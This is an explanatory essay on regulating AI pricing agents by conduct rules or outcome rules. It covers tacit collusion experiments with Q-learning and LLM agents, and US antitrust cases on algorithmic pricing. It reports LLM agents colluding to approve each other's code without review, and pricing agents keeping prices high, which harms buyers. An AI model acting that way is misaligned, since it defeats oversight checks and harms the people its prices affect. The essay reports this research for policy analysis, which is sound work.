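# Regulating AI by prohibited conduct or by harmful outcomes and equilibria

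## Two kinds of rule, and harms that no one chose

Regulation is the use of binding commands to bring about results that would not otherwise occur. A command can forbid or require an act, or it can attach a consequence to a result, whatever acts caused it. Lawyers and economists have argued for decades over which kind to use, mostly for factories, cars and workplaces. The choice matters for artificial intelligence because programs now set prices, trade shares and negotiate for firms, and they respond to one another. Their separate choices can add up to high prices or an unstable market even when no program, and no person behind one, does anything that a rule forbids.

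### Acts and results

A driver who goes through a stop sign gets a ticket, even on an empty road. The stop sign is a conduct rule, which a person breaks by doing a specified act, whatever follows from it. The US National Academies' *Conceptual Framework for Regulatory Design*, a 2018 chapter on safety regulation, describes a different approach in American fuel economy regulation. The regulator requires each carmaker to reach a set fuel economy average across its whole fleet, but does not dictate a car's weight, engine size or aerodynamics, and leaves the means to the company. This is an outcome rule, because it applies to a measured result rather than to the acts that produced it.

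Two more kinds of rule lie between these. One is the design rule, a conduct rule about how a firm builds a program or what data the program may use. For instance, a rule might ban feeding rivals' unpublished prices into pricing software. A firm breaks it by loading the data, whether or not any price goes up. The idea is much older than software. *Economic Analysis of the General Structure of the Law* (Shavell, 2003) gives the example of a hotel that the state fines for operating without the sprinklers a safety regulation requires, even if there is never a fire.

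An interaction rule changes how often, how fast or on what information actors respond to one another. Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies*, suggest one for a prediction market in which AI agents bet on future events. If the agents herd towards early signals and minority views disappear, the platform could delay disclosing everyone's combined positions. This would give agents less to copy without ordering them to trade differently.

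### How separate choices settle somewhere bad

Suppose two sellers, A and B, offer the same product, and each picks a high or low price every week. The table shows their weekly profits in thousands of dollars.

| | B charges high | B charges low |
|---|---|---|
| A charges high | A earns 10, B earns 10 | A earns 2, B earns 14 |
| A charges low | A earns 14, B earns 2 | A earns 6, B earns 6 |

An actor's best response is the choice that serves it best, given what the others do. If B charges the high price, A's best response is the low price, which brings in 14 instead of 10. If B charges the low price, A's best response is still the low price, which brings in 6 instead of 2. The same holds for B, so both charge the low price, and neither gains by changing its own price alone. Such a situation is called an equilibrium.

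This equilibrium is bad for the sellers, who would each earn 10 if both charged high. Buyers benefit from it, and competition law has no reason to interfere. But the same payoffs can describe a situation nobody would want to protect. Suppose two plants draw their water from the same lake, and "high" means treating waste while "low" means dumping it in the lake. Each plant ends up with 6 instead of 10, and the lake is polluted. Neither plant can fix this alone, since the first to start treating its waste drops from 6 to 2.

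The equilibrium that hurts buyers is possible only if the sellers compete for more than one week. Suppose each seller sees the other's last price and charges high as long as the other always has, but charges low for good after a single low price. Let *d* be the chance that the market continues for another week. A seller who keeps charging high expects to earn 10/(1 − *d*) in total. A seller who undercuts earns 14 once and then 6 a week while the market lasts, for an expected total of 14 + 6*d*/(1 − *d*). Staying high is at least as good whenever *d* is one half or more. At *d* = 0.9, staying high is worth 100 and undercutting is worth 68.

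Both sellers therefore keep their prices high without communicating, each making a best response to the other's plan. Economists call this tacit collusion, and pricing programs have reached it in experiments. The low price is also an equilibrium, because two sellers who always charge it are making best responses to each other. The payoffs alone do not determine which equilibrium a market reaches.

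The high price depends on how quickly sellers react. If the rival needs *k* weeks to respond, the undercutter earns 14 for *k* weeks instead of one, and the high price survives only if *d* to the power *k* is at least one half. At *d* = 0.9, the high price survives a lag of six weeks (0.53) but not seven (0.48). An interaction rule that slowed the sellers' responses could therefore end the high price without proof of an agreement and without an official deciding what a fair price would be. It could also achieve nothing, since buyers would pay the same price if the lag rose from one week to only five. Real sellers have more than two prices and seldom punish one another for ever, so the exact thresholds mean little, but slower reactions do make undercutting more attractive.

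### One factory and a whole river

An outcome rule can apply to the output of a single firm or to the combined effect of many parties, and the two raise very different difficulties. A limit on a factory's emissions covers what comes out of one chimney, and the firm that owns the chimney is responsible for meeting it. A limit on pollution in a river covers everything that everyone upstream has put into the water.

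The standard vocabulary tends to obscure this. The National Academies classify regulations by whether they require means or ends, and by whether they are "micro" (aimed at one contributing cause) or "macro" (aimed at the final problem). But the typical example of a macro rule, an employer's duty to keep the workplace free from recognised hazards, still falls on a single employer. When many parties produce a result together, someone has to work out the duty of each.

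Suppose a river can safely carry 100 kilograms of a pollutant a day, and five plants discharge 25 each, for a total of 125. If any one plant stopped, the river would be back at its limit, so each of the five made the difference. Then a sixth plant opens and the total rises to 150. If any one plant stopped now, the river would still be over the limit, so each of the six can truthfully say that the harm would have happened without it. A court that asked only whether the harm would have occurred but for the defendant's act would hold all the plants responsible in the first case and none in the second, even though the original five discharge the same amount in both.

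Only outcome rules that limit a combined effect, such as the total pollution in a river, raise the problem of dividing responsibility among the contributors. A regulator can allot each plant a share in advance, but then it has to measure each plant's discharge and is again setting limits on individual factories. It can charge every plant for the total pollution, as some economists have proposed for farm runoff. Or it can stop assigning shares and change the conditions under which all the plants operate. High market prices raise the same problem, since seller A's high price is profitable only because seller B charges one too.

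With AI the division is harder still. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) describes a "many-hands problem" that arises when several actors share responsibility for managing a risk. For a single AI system, these actors form a supply chain, where a developer trains the model, other firms adapt it, and a bank or a shop uses it. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, point out that nobody in such a chain has a complete picture of it. When agents from many firms interact, many of these chains are involved. *Operational Agency* (2026) considers an agent that absorbs strategies from thousands of other agents on a shared platform and then does harm, and concludes that the harm may not be traceable to any one person's choices.

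### What each kind of rule promises

A driver at a stop sign knows beforehand what not to do, and a camera can show whether they did it. Conduct rules are attractive because they give fair notice, identify a definite person to blame, and make violations easy to prove. But they cover only the harmful conduct that their writers foresaw, while an outcome rule also covers harm caused in ways that nobody thought to list.

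For Shavell, much of the choice depends on who knows more. If the state cannot tell how likely it is that someone will step on an exposed live wire, penalizing actual injuries works better than penalizing exposed wires, because an injury is evidence of the danger. If the state knows that an insecticide causes cancer and the people using it do not, the state should step in before the harm occurs. The US Environmental Protection Agency relied on the first kind of reasoning in a Supreme Court dispute with San Francisco over sewage. According to The Regulatory Review's *Shifting the Burden of Dirty Waters*, the agency argued that treatment plant managers understand their systems better than it does and are better placed to plan the remedy, but the Court was not persuaded.

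The choice between the two kinds of rule depends on the actor's assets as well as on knowledge. In one of Shavell's examples, an act gives a person a benefit of 50 and has a 10 percent chance of causing harm of 1,000. The expected harm is 100, so the act is not worth doing. A penalty imposed only after harm deters only people with at least 500 to lose, since a tenth of 500 is 50, while a certain penalty for the act itself deters anyone with at least 50. Outcome rules are therefore weakest against large, unlikely harms caused by actors with few assets, such as a small firm whose trading program could help set off a crash.

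Outcome rules also tend to become more like conduct rules once officials apply them. Data protection law and British financial regulation both require firms to achieve stated results, and in theory the reason for a failure does not matter. Reed and colleagues observe that regulators then publish guidance on how to behave and are more lenient with firms that followed it. The resulting duty is something like due diligence, which is stricter than reasonable care but well short of absolute. A statute's label is therefore weak evidence of which kind of rule a firm faces.

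### What changes when the actors are learning agents

A learning agent is a program, sometimes built on a language model, that adjusts its behaviour to the results it observes. Many conduct rules are hard to apply to such programs because the rules depend on a state of mind. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) notes that British law often decides liability by what an actor expected, knew or intended. Competition law often prohibits behaviour intended to drive rivals out of business, and *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) argues that such laws become unenforceable if courts refuse to find intent in an algorithm.

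A duty framed around results can avoid this problem, at least when one organisation runs the system. The Dutch tax authority used automated scoring that marked thousands of benefit applicants from certain minorities as suspected fraudsters. It argued that no human had personally decided to discriminate. Reed and colleagues report that the data protection regulator rejected this defence and held that deploying such a system and using its output carries responsibility. In a market where many firms run agents, there may be no single organisation to hold responsible. Building agents that obey the law is only a partial answer. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) argues that existing law was not written for programs of such speed and scale, and that agents that comply with it may still produce harmful results.

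Programs can cut the two sellers' reaction lag from weeks to seconds. That speed also leaves little time for human supervision. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study for the Australian government, warn that a failure can spread through a group of agents faster than a person can step in. They add that dismissal and liability deter employees but not agents, so any deterrent has to work through the firm that deploys the agent.

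Many of the agents may also be copies. Firms can run any number of instances from one specification, and any flaw in it then appears in all of them. Reed and colleagues expect agents with similar foundation models and overlapping training data to converge on similar strategies without any collaboration. They go too far in saying that correlated behaviour among humans is always intentional, since depositors can run on a bank without conspiring, but human markets do not contain a population of identical decision-makers. One advantage for a regulator is that a single correction to the shared model can reach every copy.

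The other convenience of software is that investigators can rerun it to see what prices it would have set had it reacted more slowly, which is impossible with human shopkeepers. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, recommend simulation followed by staged tests that gradually increase exposure to real consequences. Reed and colleagues object that a generative model's precise response is unpredictable and irreproducible. That is a serious obstacle to explaining one past decision, but less of one to measuring an outcome, since a tester can run the same market a thousand times and count how often prices climb. The larger difficulty is getting access to other firms' agents. Lee and colleagues stress that collective behaviour cannot be reliably inferred from single agents, and in a competitive market each firm has only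 its own.

### Four questions for any rule

Actors adapt to rules just as they adapt to one another. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) argues that regulation becomes part of the environment in which strategies form, and that its effects can be far from what policymakers intended. It therefore helps to trace a rule from its trigger to the harm. Suppose A and B first agreed on the high price over lunch, in a country that bans price agreements.

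1. **What triggers the rule?** The agreement does. The high price alone would not.
2. **What must someone prove?** That A and B agreed, whether from messages, from witnesses or by inference from how they behaved.
3. **Who must change what?** Both sellers must stop making agreements, so the lunches end. Nobody has to lower a price.
4. **Does the harm then stop?** Quite possibly not. Each seller still sees the other's price within a week, and at *d* = 0.9 holding the high price is still worth 100 against 68 for undercutting.

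## Pricing programs that learn to keep prices high

After A and B stop meeting for lunch, the price can stay high because each seller expects the other to respond to a price cut by cutting its own price. Two people who have talked can easily form that expectation. To test whether programs can learn to keep prices high in the same way, economists have built small artificial markets in which programs set every price and can communicate only through those prices.

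### A table of profits filled in by trial and error

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, ran the experiment that much later work copies. Two learning programs each sell one product, which costs 1 per unit to make. A seller *i* that charges the price *p*ᵢ sells the quantity

*q*ᵢ = exp((2 − *p*ᵢ)/0.25) / [1 + Σⱼ exp((2 − *p*ⱼ)/0.25)]

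and earns (*p*ᵢ − 1) × *q*ᵢ. The sum runs over all sellers, including *i*. The 2 stands for the quality of the products, the 1 in the denominator for the option of buying nothing, and the 0.25 for how loyal buyers are to a product they like (a smaller number would send more of them to the cheapest seller). If two sellers respond only to each other's current price, both charge about 1.47. A monopolist who owned both products would charge about 1.92.

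The programs use a method called Q-learning. Each one keeps a table with a row for every pair of prices the two sellers might have charged last period and a column for every price it might charge now. With 15 possible prices, that makes 225 rows and 3,375 entries. An entry is an estimate of all the profit, present and future, that follows from charging that price in that situation. Every period goes as follows:

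1. The program finds the row for the prices that both sellers charged last period.
2. It charges the price with the highest entry in that row, or else a random price. At the start every choice is random. In the main version of the experiment the random share falls to 67% after 100,000 periods and to about 2% after a million.
3. It records its profit. The two new prices determine its row for the next period.
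4. It revises the one entry it has just used. The new entry is 0.85 × the old entry + 0.15 × (the profit just earned + *d* × the highest entry in the new row), where *d* is the weight on the future, as in the example of A and B.

These steps contain no rule about a rival's interests or punishment. But because of the last term, a price cut that brings high profits today can still get a low entry if it leads to a row where profits are low.

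Researchers measure the result with a collusion index: (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit). It is 0 when sellers earn the competitive profit and 1 when they earn the monopoly profit. Across 10,000 combinations of learning speed and exploration, Calvano and colleagues found average values between 0.70 and 0.90. The index averaged 0.85 over 1,000 sessions of the main version. With three sellers it was 0.64, and with four it was 0.56.

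To test what kept the price high, the researchers waited until the programs had settled, forced one to cut its price for a single period, and then let both carry on as they had learned. If the settled price was 1.78, the other program typically dropped to about 1.54 in the next period. Both usually returned to the settled price within five to seven periods. The cut was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases, and it lowered the cutter's total discounted profit by 3 to 4% on average. After a small cut, both programs went below the cut price, which makes sense as a punishment but is hard to explain as a drift back to the settled price.

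Programs with no memory of past prices, which therefore cannot punish rivals, priced almost competitively, and so did programs with little foresight. At *d* = 0.35 the index fell to 0.16, and the coarse list of prices could account for most of the 0.16 that remained. The result for low foresight indirectly supports interaction rules, because a longer reaction lag also makes future retaliation count for less.

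The method is slow. With moderate settings, the programs needed 850,000 periods to settle, or about eight years at five minutes a period. A firm could train its program in a simulation first, but the skill transfers poorly. The index dropped from 0.85 to about 0.20 after trained programs switched to new partners, then recovered most of the way in less than a tenth of the original time.

### Language models skip the training

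A language model is already trained, so a shop could use it to set prices from the first day. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) used GPT-4 to set prices for each of two competing sellers in the same market. In each of 300 periods, the model received its instructions, recent prices, its own recent sales, and the notes it had written in the previous period. The instructions were to maximise the user's long-run profit. They did not mention collusion, retaliation, or that the competitor was a program.

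The researchers compared two versions of the instructions, with 21 runs each. One ended with a reminder that "you should not take actions which undermine profitability". The other included the statement that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold". Both led to prices above the competitive level, but the profitability wording produced much higher prices and near-monopoly profits. Under the undercutting wording, the average price was 1.69, and the reported profits give a collusion index of about 0.55. When asked, models given either wording responded that a lower price sells more, so the difference was not due to one group lacking this information.

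Because software can be reset, the researchers could also test why prices stayed high. They returned runs to an earlier period and replaced the model's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war, which raised the next price by about 0.04. Sentences about undercutting lowered it by about as much. Actual retaliation was mild. Under the profitability wording, a rival's price cut of 0.10 was associated with a cut of only about 0.01 in the next period, far less than the Q-learning programs' response. Notes about avoiding a price war therefore seem to have kept prices high more than actual retaliation did.

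The effect is weaker in newer and different models, but it persists. In February 2026 Fish and colleagues repeated the profitability wording with GPT-5.2 and found an average price of 1.79 and profits that correspond to an index of 0.43. Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, used DeepSeek-V3.1 and again found higher prices under the profitability wording, with 76% of runs above the competitive price, but the average price under the undercutting wording was below the competitive price. The effect of wording therefore carries over to another model better than the level of prices does. A design rule that prescribed approved instructions would have to be checked against every new model.

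### Four vendors in one market

Competing shops will often buy their software from different vendors. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, tested this case with four sellers and models from four companies: Google's Gemini, Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT and DeepSeek. Each was its provider's cheapest model, with reasoning set to the minimum. The demand formula was the same as before, but with four sellers the benchmarks change:

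| | Competitive | Monopoly |
|---|---|---|
| Price | 1.33 | 2.05 |
| Profit per firm | 0.08 | 0.20 |

Firms in this market have a strong incentive to undercut their rivals. If one firm alone cuts its price from 2.05 to 1.50, its profit rises from 0.20 to 0.34, and each rival earns 0.08.

Lee tested 11 market compositions: four in which all firms used the same model, six in which two firms used one model and two used another, and one with all four models. Each had 20 runs of 200 periods. The agents received the last 20 periods of prices and their own short notes, and could not communicate. The results below come from the last 50 periods. A run counts as near-monopoly if its index is at least 0.6, and as settled if prices changed in at most five of those periods.

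| Models in the market | Collusion index | Average price | Near-monopoly runs (of 20) | Settled runs (of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 0.79 | 1.91 | 17 | 19 |
| Gemini | 0.72 | 2.29 | 16 | 19 |
| DeepSeek | 0.24 | 1.51 | 5 | 14 |
| GPT | −0.15 | 2.62 | 4 | 0 |
| Gemini and Claude | 0.92 | 2.08 | 19 | 20 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek | 0.73 | 1.82 | 14 | 14 |
| Gemini and GPT | 0.35 | 2.06 | 6 | 1 |
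| Claude and DeepSeek | 0.33 | 1.56 | 5 | 16 |
| Claude and GPT | −0.04 | 1.55 | 6 | 3 |
| GPT and DeepSeek | −0.11 | 1.55 | 4 | 2 |
| All four | 0.02 | 1.41 | 3 | 5 |

The GPT row shows how a profit index can mislead. Its index is below zero, which looks like fierce competition, but the average price was well above what a monopolist would charge. Profits were low because prices had risen so high that many buyers left. If all four firms charge 3.00, the demand formula gives each a profit of only 0.034 and the market an index of −0.40. Buyers in the all-GPT and all-Gemini markets were on average worse off than they would have been under a cartel. An outcome rule triggered by excess profit would have treated the GPT market as competitive, but one triggered by high prices would have applied to it.

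Mixing models did not reliably lower prices. The mixed markets averaged an index of 0.31 and the single-model markets 0.40, a gap that could easily be chance. Prices depended more on which models were present. Every Gemini firm opened at 3.00 and every Claude firm at 2.50. Prices then fell for about 30 periods, after which both models nearly stopped adjusting, so markets with Gemini tended to settle higher. Two GPT firms were enough to keep most markets from settling. The market with all four models had an index far below the single-model average, with half its runs near the competitive price. The evidence for each particular mixture is weaker, because none of the effects of mixing passes Lee's main test after correction for the number of comparisons.

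Retaliation explains less here than it did with Q-learning. After period 30, when a rival undercut them, Gemini firms lowered their price in the next period only 22% of the time, and Claude firms 18%. In four of the all-Gemini runs, prices stayed at 3.00, every firm's opening price, although the demand formula implies that a firm that cut alone to 2.00 would have earned about 0.49 instead of 0.034. An interaction rule that slowed responses would achieve little in such a market because the firms hardly respond to one another.

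### The firm that raises the price collects least

In the markets shared by Gemini and DeepSeek, the Gemini firms charged 1.85 on average and the DeepSeek firms 1.79. That six-cent difference had a large effect on profits, which were equivalent to an index of 0.87 for the DeepSeek firms and 0.59 for the Gemini firms. Across all the two-model markets, DeepSeek earned the most, followed by Claude, Gemini and GPT. (When all four competed, Claude earned slightly more than DeepSeek.) Gemini did the most to raise prices but earned the least of the three models that could keep them high. GPT earned even less, mainly because its prices kept fluctuating.

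A firm a few cents cheaper than its rivals sells more, and the price gap lasted because the firms that kept their prices high seldom responded when rivals undercut them slightly. Fish and colleagues saw something similar with two sellers. When one had the profitability wording and the other had the undercutting wording, the undercutter charged less and earned more.

This makes it awkward to assign blame by conduct. A rule against leading prices upward would penalise the Gemini firms, which gained least from the collusion. A rule based on the biggest gain would reach the DeepSeek firms, which had charged slightly less than their rivals, something competition law normally encourages. The ranking will not last, since the models change every few months, but any rule that divides responsibility by who led or who profited would still have to deal with the fact that the firms that lead may not be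 the ones that profit most.

### Differences that weaken collusion

In the example of A and B, both sellers had to value the future enough to keep the price high. Suppose A still sees a 0.9 chance each week that the market will continue, but B acts as if the chance were 0.4. Staying at the high price is then worth 10/0.6, or about 16.7, to B, while undercutting is worth 14 + 6 × 0.4/0.6 = 18. B therefore undercuts, even though A is patient.

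Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, tested pricing agents built on DeepSeek-R1, an open model. Two patient agents settled on prices about 22% above the competitive level. That gap fell to 10% when one agent was patient and the other shortsighted, 8% when a patient language model faced a Q-learning program that was still learning, and 7% when one agent had more data on its competitor's past prices. An agent cannot respond to a price cut it cannot see, so limiting what sellers know about each other may do more to prevent collusion than warning them against it.

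Some differences between the agents did not prevent collusion. A large and a small version of the same model still reached 21%, with the larger one leading and the smaller one following. Adding sellers reduced collusion only beyond three, as three agents reached 36%, four 11% and five 3%. On these figures, an authority could prevent a large price rise by blocking a merger from four sellers to three, but encouraging a third seller to enter a two-seller market might raise prices.

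These results conflict with Lee's less than they seem to, because buying from different vendors does not by itself make sellers differ in patience or information. Lee notes that a separate experiment on written prohibitions also found no reliable benefit from mixing vendors.

### High prices by mistake

Many economists do not consider a high price alone to be collusion. Calvano and colleagues use the word only when sellers keep prices high by rewarding rivals that do the same and punishing those that cut prices. Without these incentives, a price may be high because the seller's pricing software has failed to learn that a lower one would be more profitable. Calvano and colleagues expect firms to quickly drop software that makes this mistake.

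Some high prices in the laboratory come from this kind of failure. Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats*, describe programs that remember too little to threaten anyone but still price high if they explore too little. They also cite work on identical programs that make no random choices. Such programs always charge the same price at the same time, so neither learns what it would earn by undercutting the other. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) shows that unlucky starting values can lock Q-learning firms into high prices permanently, without any punishment. It also cites simulations in which programs priced competitively once they also estimated the profit from prices they had not charged.

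Researchers dispute how far this undermines the original experiment. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) cites work in which Q-learning with enough random exploration did not collude. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues reply in *Algorithmic Collusion* that programs that explore at random learn genuinely collusive strategies. Part of the disagreement may be about how long the exploration lasts, since in the 2020 experiment it fades almost to nothing. The responses to forced price cuts remain hard to explain without collusion, because a program that had merely failed to learn to undercut would not be expected to respond to a rival's cut with a price war and then return to the high price.

 

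Buyers pay the same whether high prices come from learned tit-for-tat or from statistical error. A conduct rule against retaliation would miss the errors, while an outcome rule would cover both. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) makes the same distinction, which also matters for tests of sellers' price records.

### High prices without threats

Arunachaleswaran and colleagues prove that prices can be high without a threat or a mistake. Suppose buyers pay at most 1, the cheaper seller gets every sale, and production costs nothing. Seller A uses a "no-regret" program, which over time earns about as much as the best single fixed price would have. Seller B charges 0.45 or 1.00 at random, with equal probability, whatever A does.

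A can charge 0.44 and always sell, or charge 0.99 and sell half the time, which earns about 0.50 on average. Its program therefore moves to 0.99. Buyers pay 0.45 half the time and 0.99 the other half, or 0.72 on average, although ordinary competition would push the price close to zero. B never reacts to A, so it makes no threats, and A is only pursuing its own revenue.

The general result holds for any no-regret program A uses, as long as B earns at least as much as it would by pricing at random. Prices then stay at a constant fraction of the monopoly price, about 0.74 in numerical work, and both sellers share the gain. However, the proof assumes that A commits to its program and B then optimises its own pricing in response. If both use common no-regret programs in this simple market, the price falls to the competitive level.

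### Learning rules that cannot collude

*Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude* (Nisan and Zerah, 2026) identifies a broad class of pricing programs that cannot collude when both sellers use them. These programs, called domination-avoiding, almost never charge a price if another price would have earned more in nearly every past period.

The two-seller market from the start of this section shows why this works. A seller with no rival would earn the most at about 1.80, and a rival only lowers that figure, so any price above 1.80 always earns less than 1.80 would. Both programs stop using such prices. Once neither seller goes above 1.80, prices above about 1.61 always earn less than 1.61, so the programs drop those too. The highest price still in use then falls to 1.53, to 1.50 and on towards 1.47. Nisan and Zerah prove that the share of periods spent close to the competitive price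 approaches 100%.

Many standard learning methods are domination-avoiding, and they remain so when given a memory of past prices. Being no-regret is not enough, because the same proof technique does not cover every no-regret program, and some pairs of them can reach arbitrarily high prices. Q-learning is not domination-avoiding because it gives up profit now for profit later. A design rule could require domination-avoiding software, but it would have to apply to every seller. In the example without threats, B's price of 1.00 never sells anything against A's 0.99, so a domination-avoiding program would abandon it. The rule would also exclude programs that plan ahead, and planning ahead is much of what firms want from a language model.

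### After the incentive stops

A regulator that finds collusion might remove what made it profitable or replace one of the programs. Cahyono (2026), in *Sticky Collusion*, tested both remedies on language models, though not in a market. Pairs of agents checked each other's code and were allowed to approve it only after seeing its complete log. The log was always too large to send through their message channel, and a reward favoured approval. In this test, a pair colluded if both agents approved anyway.

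After a notice that the reward had ended, pairs of agents built on three different models still colluded in 56%, 100% and 97% of episodes. While there was no reward, replacing one agent stopped joint approval because the newcomer followed the rule. The remaining agent, however, still approved most of the time with two of the models and about half the time with the third. If the reward continued, collusion usually returned, even with a newcomer built on a different model. Erasing both agents' memories ended collusion in every case, as did widening the channel so that the full log fitted.

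This is only suggestive for pricing. Cahyono tried two versions of a market, but fresh agents did not price competitively from the start, so lasting collusion could not be distinguished from habit. The closest comparison is the 2020 work on retrained pairs of Q-learning agents, in which a new partner disrupted the high price only temporarily.

### From the laboratory to the shop

The experiments show that programs told only to earn profit can hold prices well above the competitive level without communicating, but not how often this happens in real markets. The simulated sellers offer one product each, face stable demand and rarely meet a new competitor. When Calvano and colleagues let a seller enter and leave at random, the index fell below 0.60. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* finds no evidence that firms widely use Q-learning to set prices.

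Fish and colleagues report that Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Alibaba's second-hand marketplace Xianyu have already adopted generative AI pricing tools. They also cite a study in which markups grew faster at firms that adopted AI pricing, though this may be because firms with growing markups are more likely to buy such tools. Field evidence from German petrol stations is consistent with the experiments.

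A careful shopkeeper might get little warning that pricing software could lead to collusion. When Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether it would lead a seller into collusion, it answered that it would not. Several shopkeepers could get the same answer and install the software in good faith, and their customers could still pay more.

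## Casino hotels and the search for an agreement

Those shopkeepers have probably not broken American competition law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890, the main federal statute against price fixing, outlaws every "contract, combination . . ., or conspiracy, in restraint of trade", and courts read all three nouns as meaning some form of agreement. Two shops that separately buy similar software have not made an agreement, so their customers have no claim under section 1, however high the prices are.

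Section 1 is a conduct rule that forbids agreeing. Competitors break it as soon as they agree on a price, even if they later charge something else, but not if they arrive at the same price without agreeing. Price fixers can go to prison, and buyers can recover three times the overcharge. Courts refuse to hear the defence that an agreed price was reasonable. For most other agreements that limit competition, courts apply a "rule of reason" and weigh the harm against the benefits.

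### Why matching a rival's price is lawful

In *Brooke Group* (1993), a case about a cigarette price war, the Supreme Court held that tacit collusion, or "conscious parallelism", is "not in itself unlawful". This occurs when a few large sellers recognise that their interests coincide and all charge more than the competitive price. The Court also doubted that it works well, because firms that cannot talk must rely on "uncertain and ambiguous signals". That doubt was reasonable for cigarette executives, but the Q-learning programs colluded using only each other's prices as signals.

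In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), telephone customers claimed that regional phone companies had agreed to stay out of one another's territories. The Supreme Court dismissed the case because each company had its own reasons to stay out. It held that a complaint must contain facts that make an agreement plausible before the case can reach discovery, the stage at which defendants hand over their documents. This rule is a problem for buyers who suspect a pricing program, since the best evidence is inside the program.

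Judges therefore look for "plus factors", facts that make an agreement a better explanation than coincidence. In *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment, Inc.* (2026), the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New Jersey, listed three: a motive to fix prices, behaviour against a firm's own interest, and signs of a traditional conspiracy. Nobody should infer an agreement if A and B both raise their prices on the day their supplier does, but a judge may suspect one if both raise prices while their warehouses fill with unsold stock.

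### Turner, Posner and Kaplow

Buyers lose the same money whether or not the sellers agreed, and lawyers have debated for more than sixty years whether the difference should matter. Donald Turner, a Harvard law professor who later ran the Justice Department's antitrust division, argued that it should in *The Definition of Agreement under the Sherman Act* (1962). Turner thought that a seller with few rivals behaves like any other seller. It picks the most profitable price under the conditions it faces, including how its rivals will react. Even if courts called the result an agreement, Turner could not see what a judge would order the sellers to do. An order to ignore rivals' reactions would require managers to act irrationally. A clearer order would have to name a price, and courts would end up regulating prices as if every such industry were a public utility.

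Richard Posner replied in *Oligopoly and the Antitrust Laws* (1969) that high prices do not follow automatically from having few sellers, because each seller has to choose not to undercut the others. He saw that choice as a kind of offer, which the others accept by not undercutting either, and considered this close enough to an agreement for section 1. He argued that courts could infer it from economic evidence, such as spare capacity that persists for years while nobody offers a discount. Courts would not need to set prices, because fines and damages could make tacit collusion unprofitable.

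The example of A and B supports Posner on penalties. If *d* is 0.9 and each seller expects a penalty of *x* thousand dollars for every week of joint high pricing, keeping the price high is worth 10 × (10 − *x*) thousand dollars. Undercutting is still worth 68 thousand, so it is more profitable whenever *x* is above 3.2. If the authority detects one such week in ten, a fine of a little over 32 thousand dollars for each detected week is enough to make sellers undercut, and no judge has to order anyone to charge the low price.

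But someone still has to decide that "high" is the collusive price. For A and B, this is clear from the table of profits. In a real market, costs and demand keep changing, and a seller who cannot tell which prices count as collusive may ignore the threat or hold prices down when costs rise. Turner's objection therefore still applies, though with less force. Posner later became a federal judge, and his 2015 opinion in a text-messaging case ruled for the phone companies because tacit collusion does not violate section 1.

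Louis Kaplow, also at Harvard, went further than Posner. In *Competition Policy and Price Fixing* (2013), he argued that the agreement test has no basis in economics, because the harm comes from sellers keeping prices high together, however they reached an understanding. When a market makes collusion easier, sellers have less need to talk, so high prices are weaker evidence that they did. Under the test, sellers therefore escape liability in the markets where collusion is easiest.

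In the United States, the Third Circuit gives less weight to motive and to acts against self-interest when a market has only a few dominant firms, because such firms might behave that way without any agreement.

The test still has two practical advantages. High and low prices are both equilibria for A and B, and lunch is a quick way to get from the low one to the high one, so a ban on such lunches prevents some collusion. People can also understand what it forbids, whereas a ban on "interdependent pricing" would leave the owner of a petrol station to work out whether matching the station across the road is a crime. Kaplow seems right about the harm, and Turner about the difficulty of giving orders to people. But both advantages shrink when programs can find the high price without such a meeting.

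### One vendor, two cities

Cendyn, a software company, sells hotels a program that recommends room rates. Each hotel continuously supplies its own prices and bookings, and the program suggests rates at least once a day. Guests of casino hotels on the Las Vegas Strip and in Atlantic City sued separately under section 1, and trial judges dismissed both cases before discovery. The appeals courts therefore had no evidence to weigh, so they had to assume that the guests' factual claims were true and decide whether those facts could amount to a violation.

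Both suits began with the theory of a hub-and-spoke conspiracy, in which the vendor is the hub and each hotel is a spoke. A contract between the vendor and one hotel is usually harmless, but an agreement among the hotels themselves, the rim of the wheel, would be price fixing.

The Las Vegas guests abandoned that theory on appeal. They argued instead that the hotels' separate software licences had together raised prices. A licence is an agreement, so the guests no longer had to prove one among the hotels. Their argument came close to asking for an outcome rule, under which a court should at least weigh the effects when competitors sign contracts with one vendor and prices then rise. In August 2025 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, rejected the argument in *Gibson v. Cendyn Group, LLC*. It treated each licence as an ordinary sale of software that left the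 hotel free to set its own prices. High prices can be evidence that an agreement did harm, but "charging a higher price by itself is not anticompetitive".

The judges worried that, under the guests' rule, a hotel that hired a painter shortly before raising its rates might have to defend the new rates in court. They also imagined a research firm that tells every hotel on the Strip that gamblers like to sleep late. Each hotel might then start charging for late check-out, and prices would go up, but the hotels would still be rivals. The example is a good reason not to treat all shared information as suspicious. It fits Cendyn less well, since a market researcher does not tell each hotel what to charge tonight.

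The Ninth Circuit left three questions open. Its analysis might have changed if the guests had claimed that Cendyn shared one hotel's confidential data with the others. The court did not decide whether a hotel restrains trade by giving a vendor binding control over its prices. Hotels that agreed among themselves to follow the recommendations, even optional ones, could still be guilty of price fixing.

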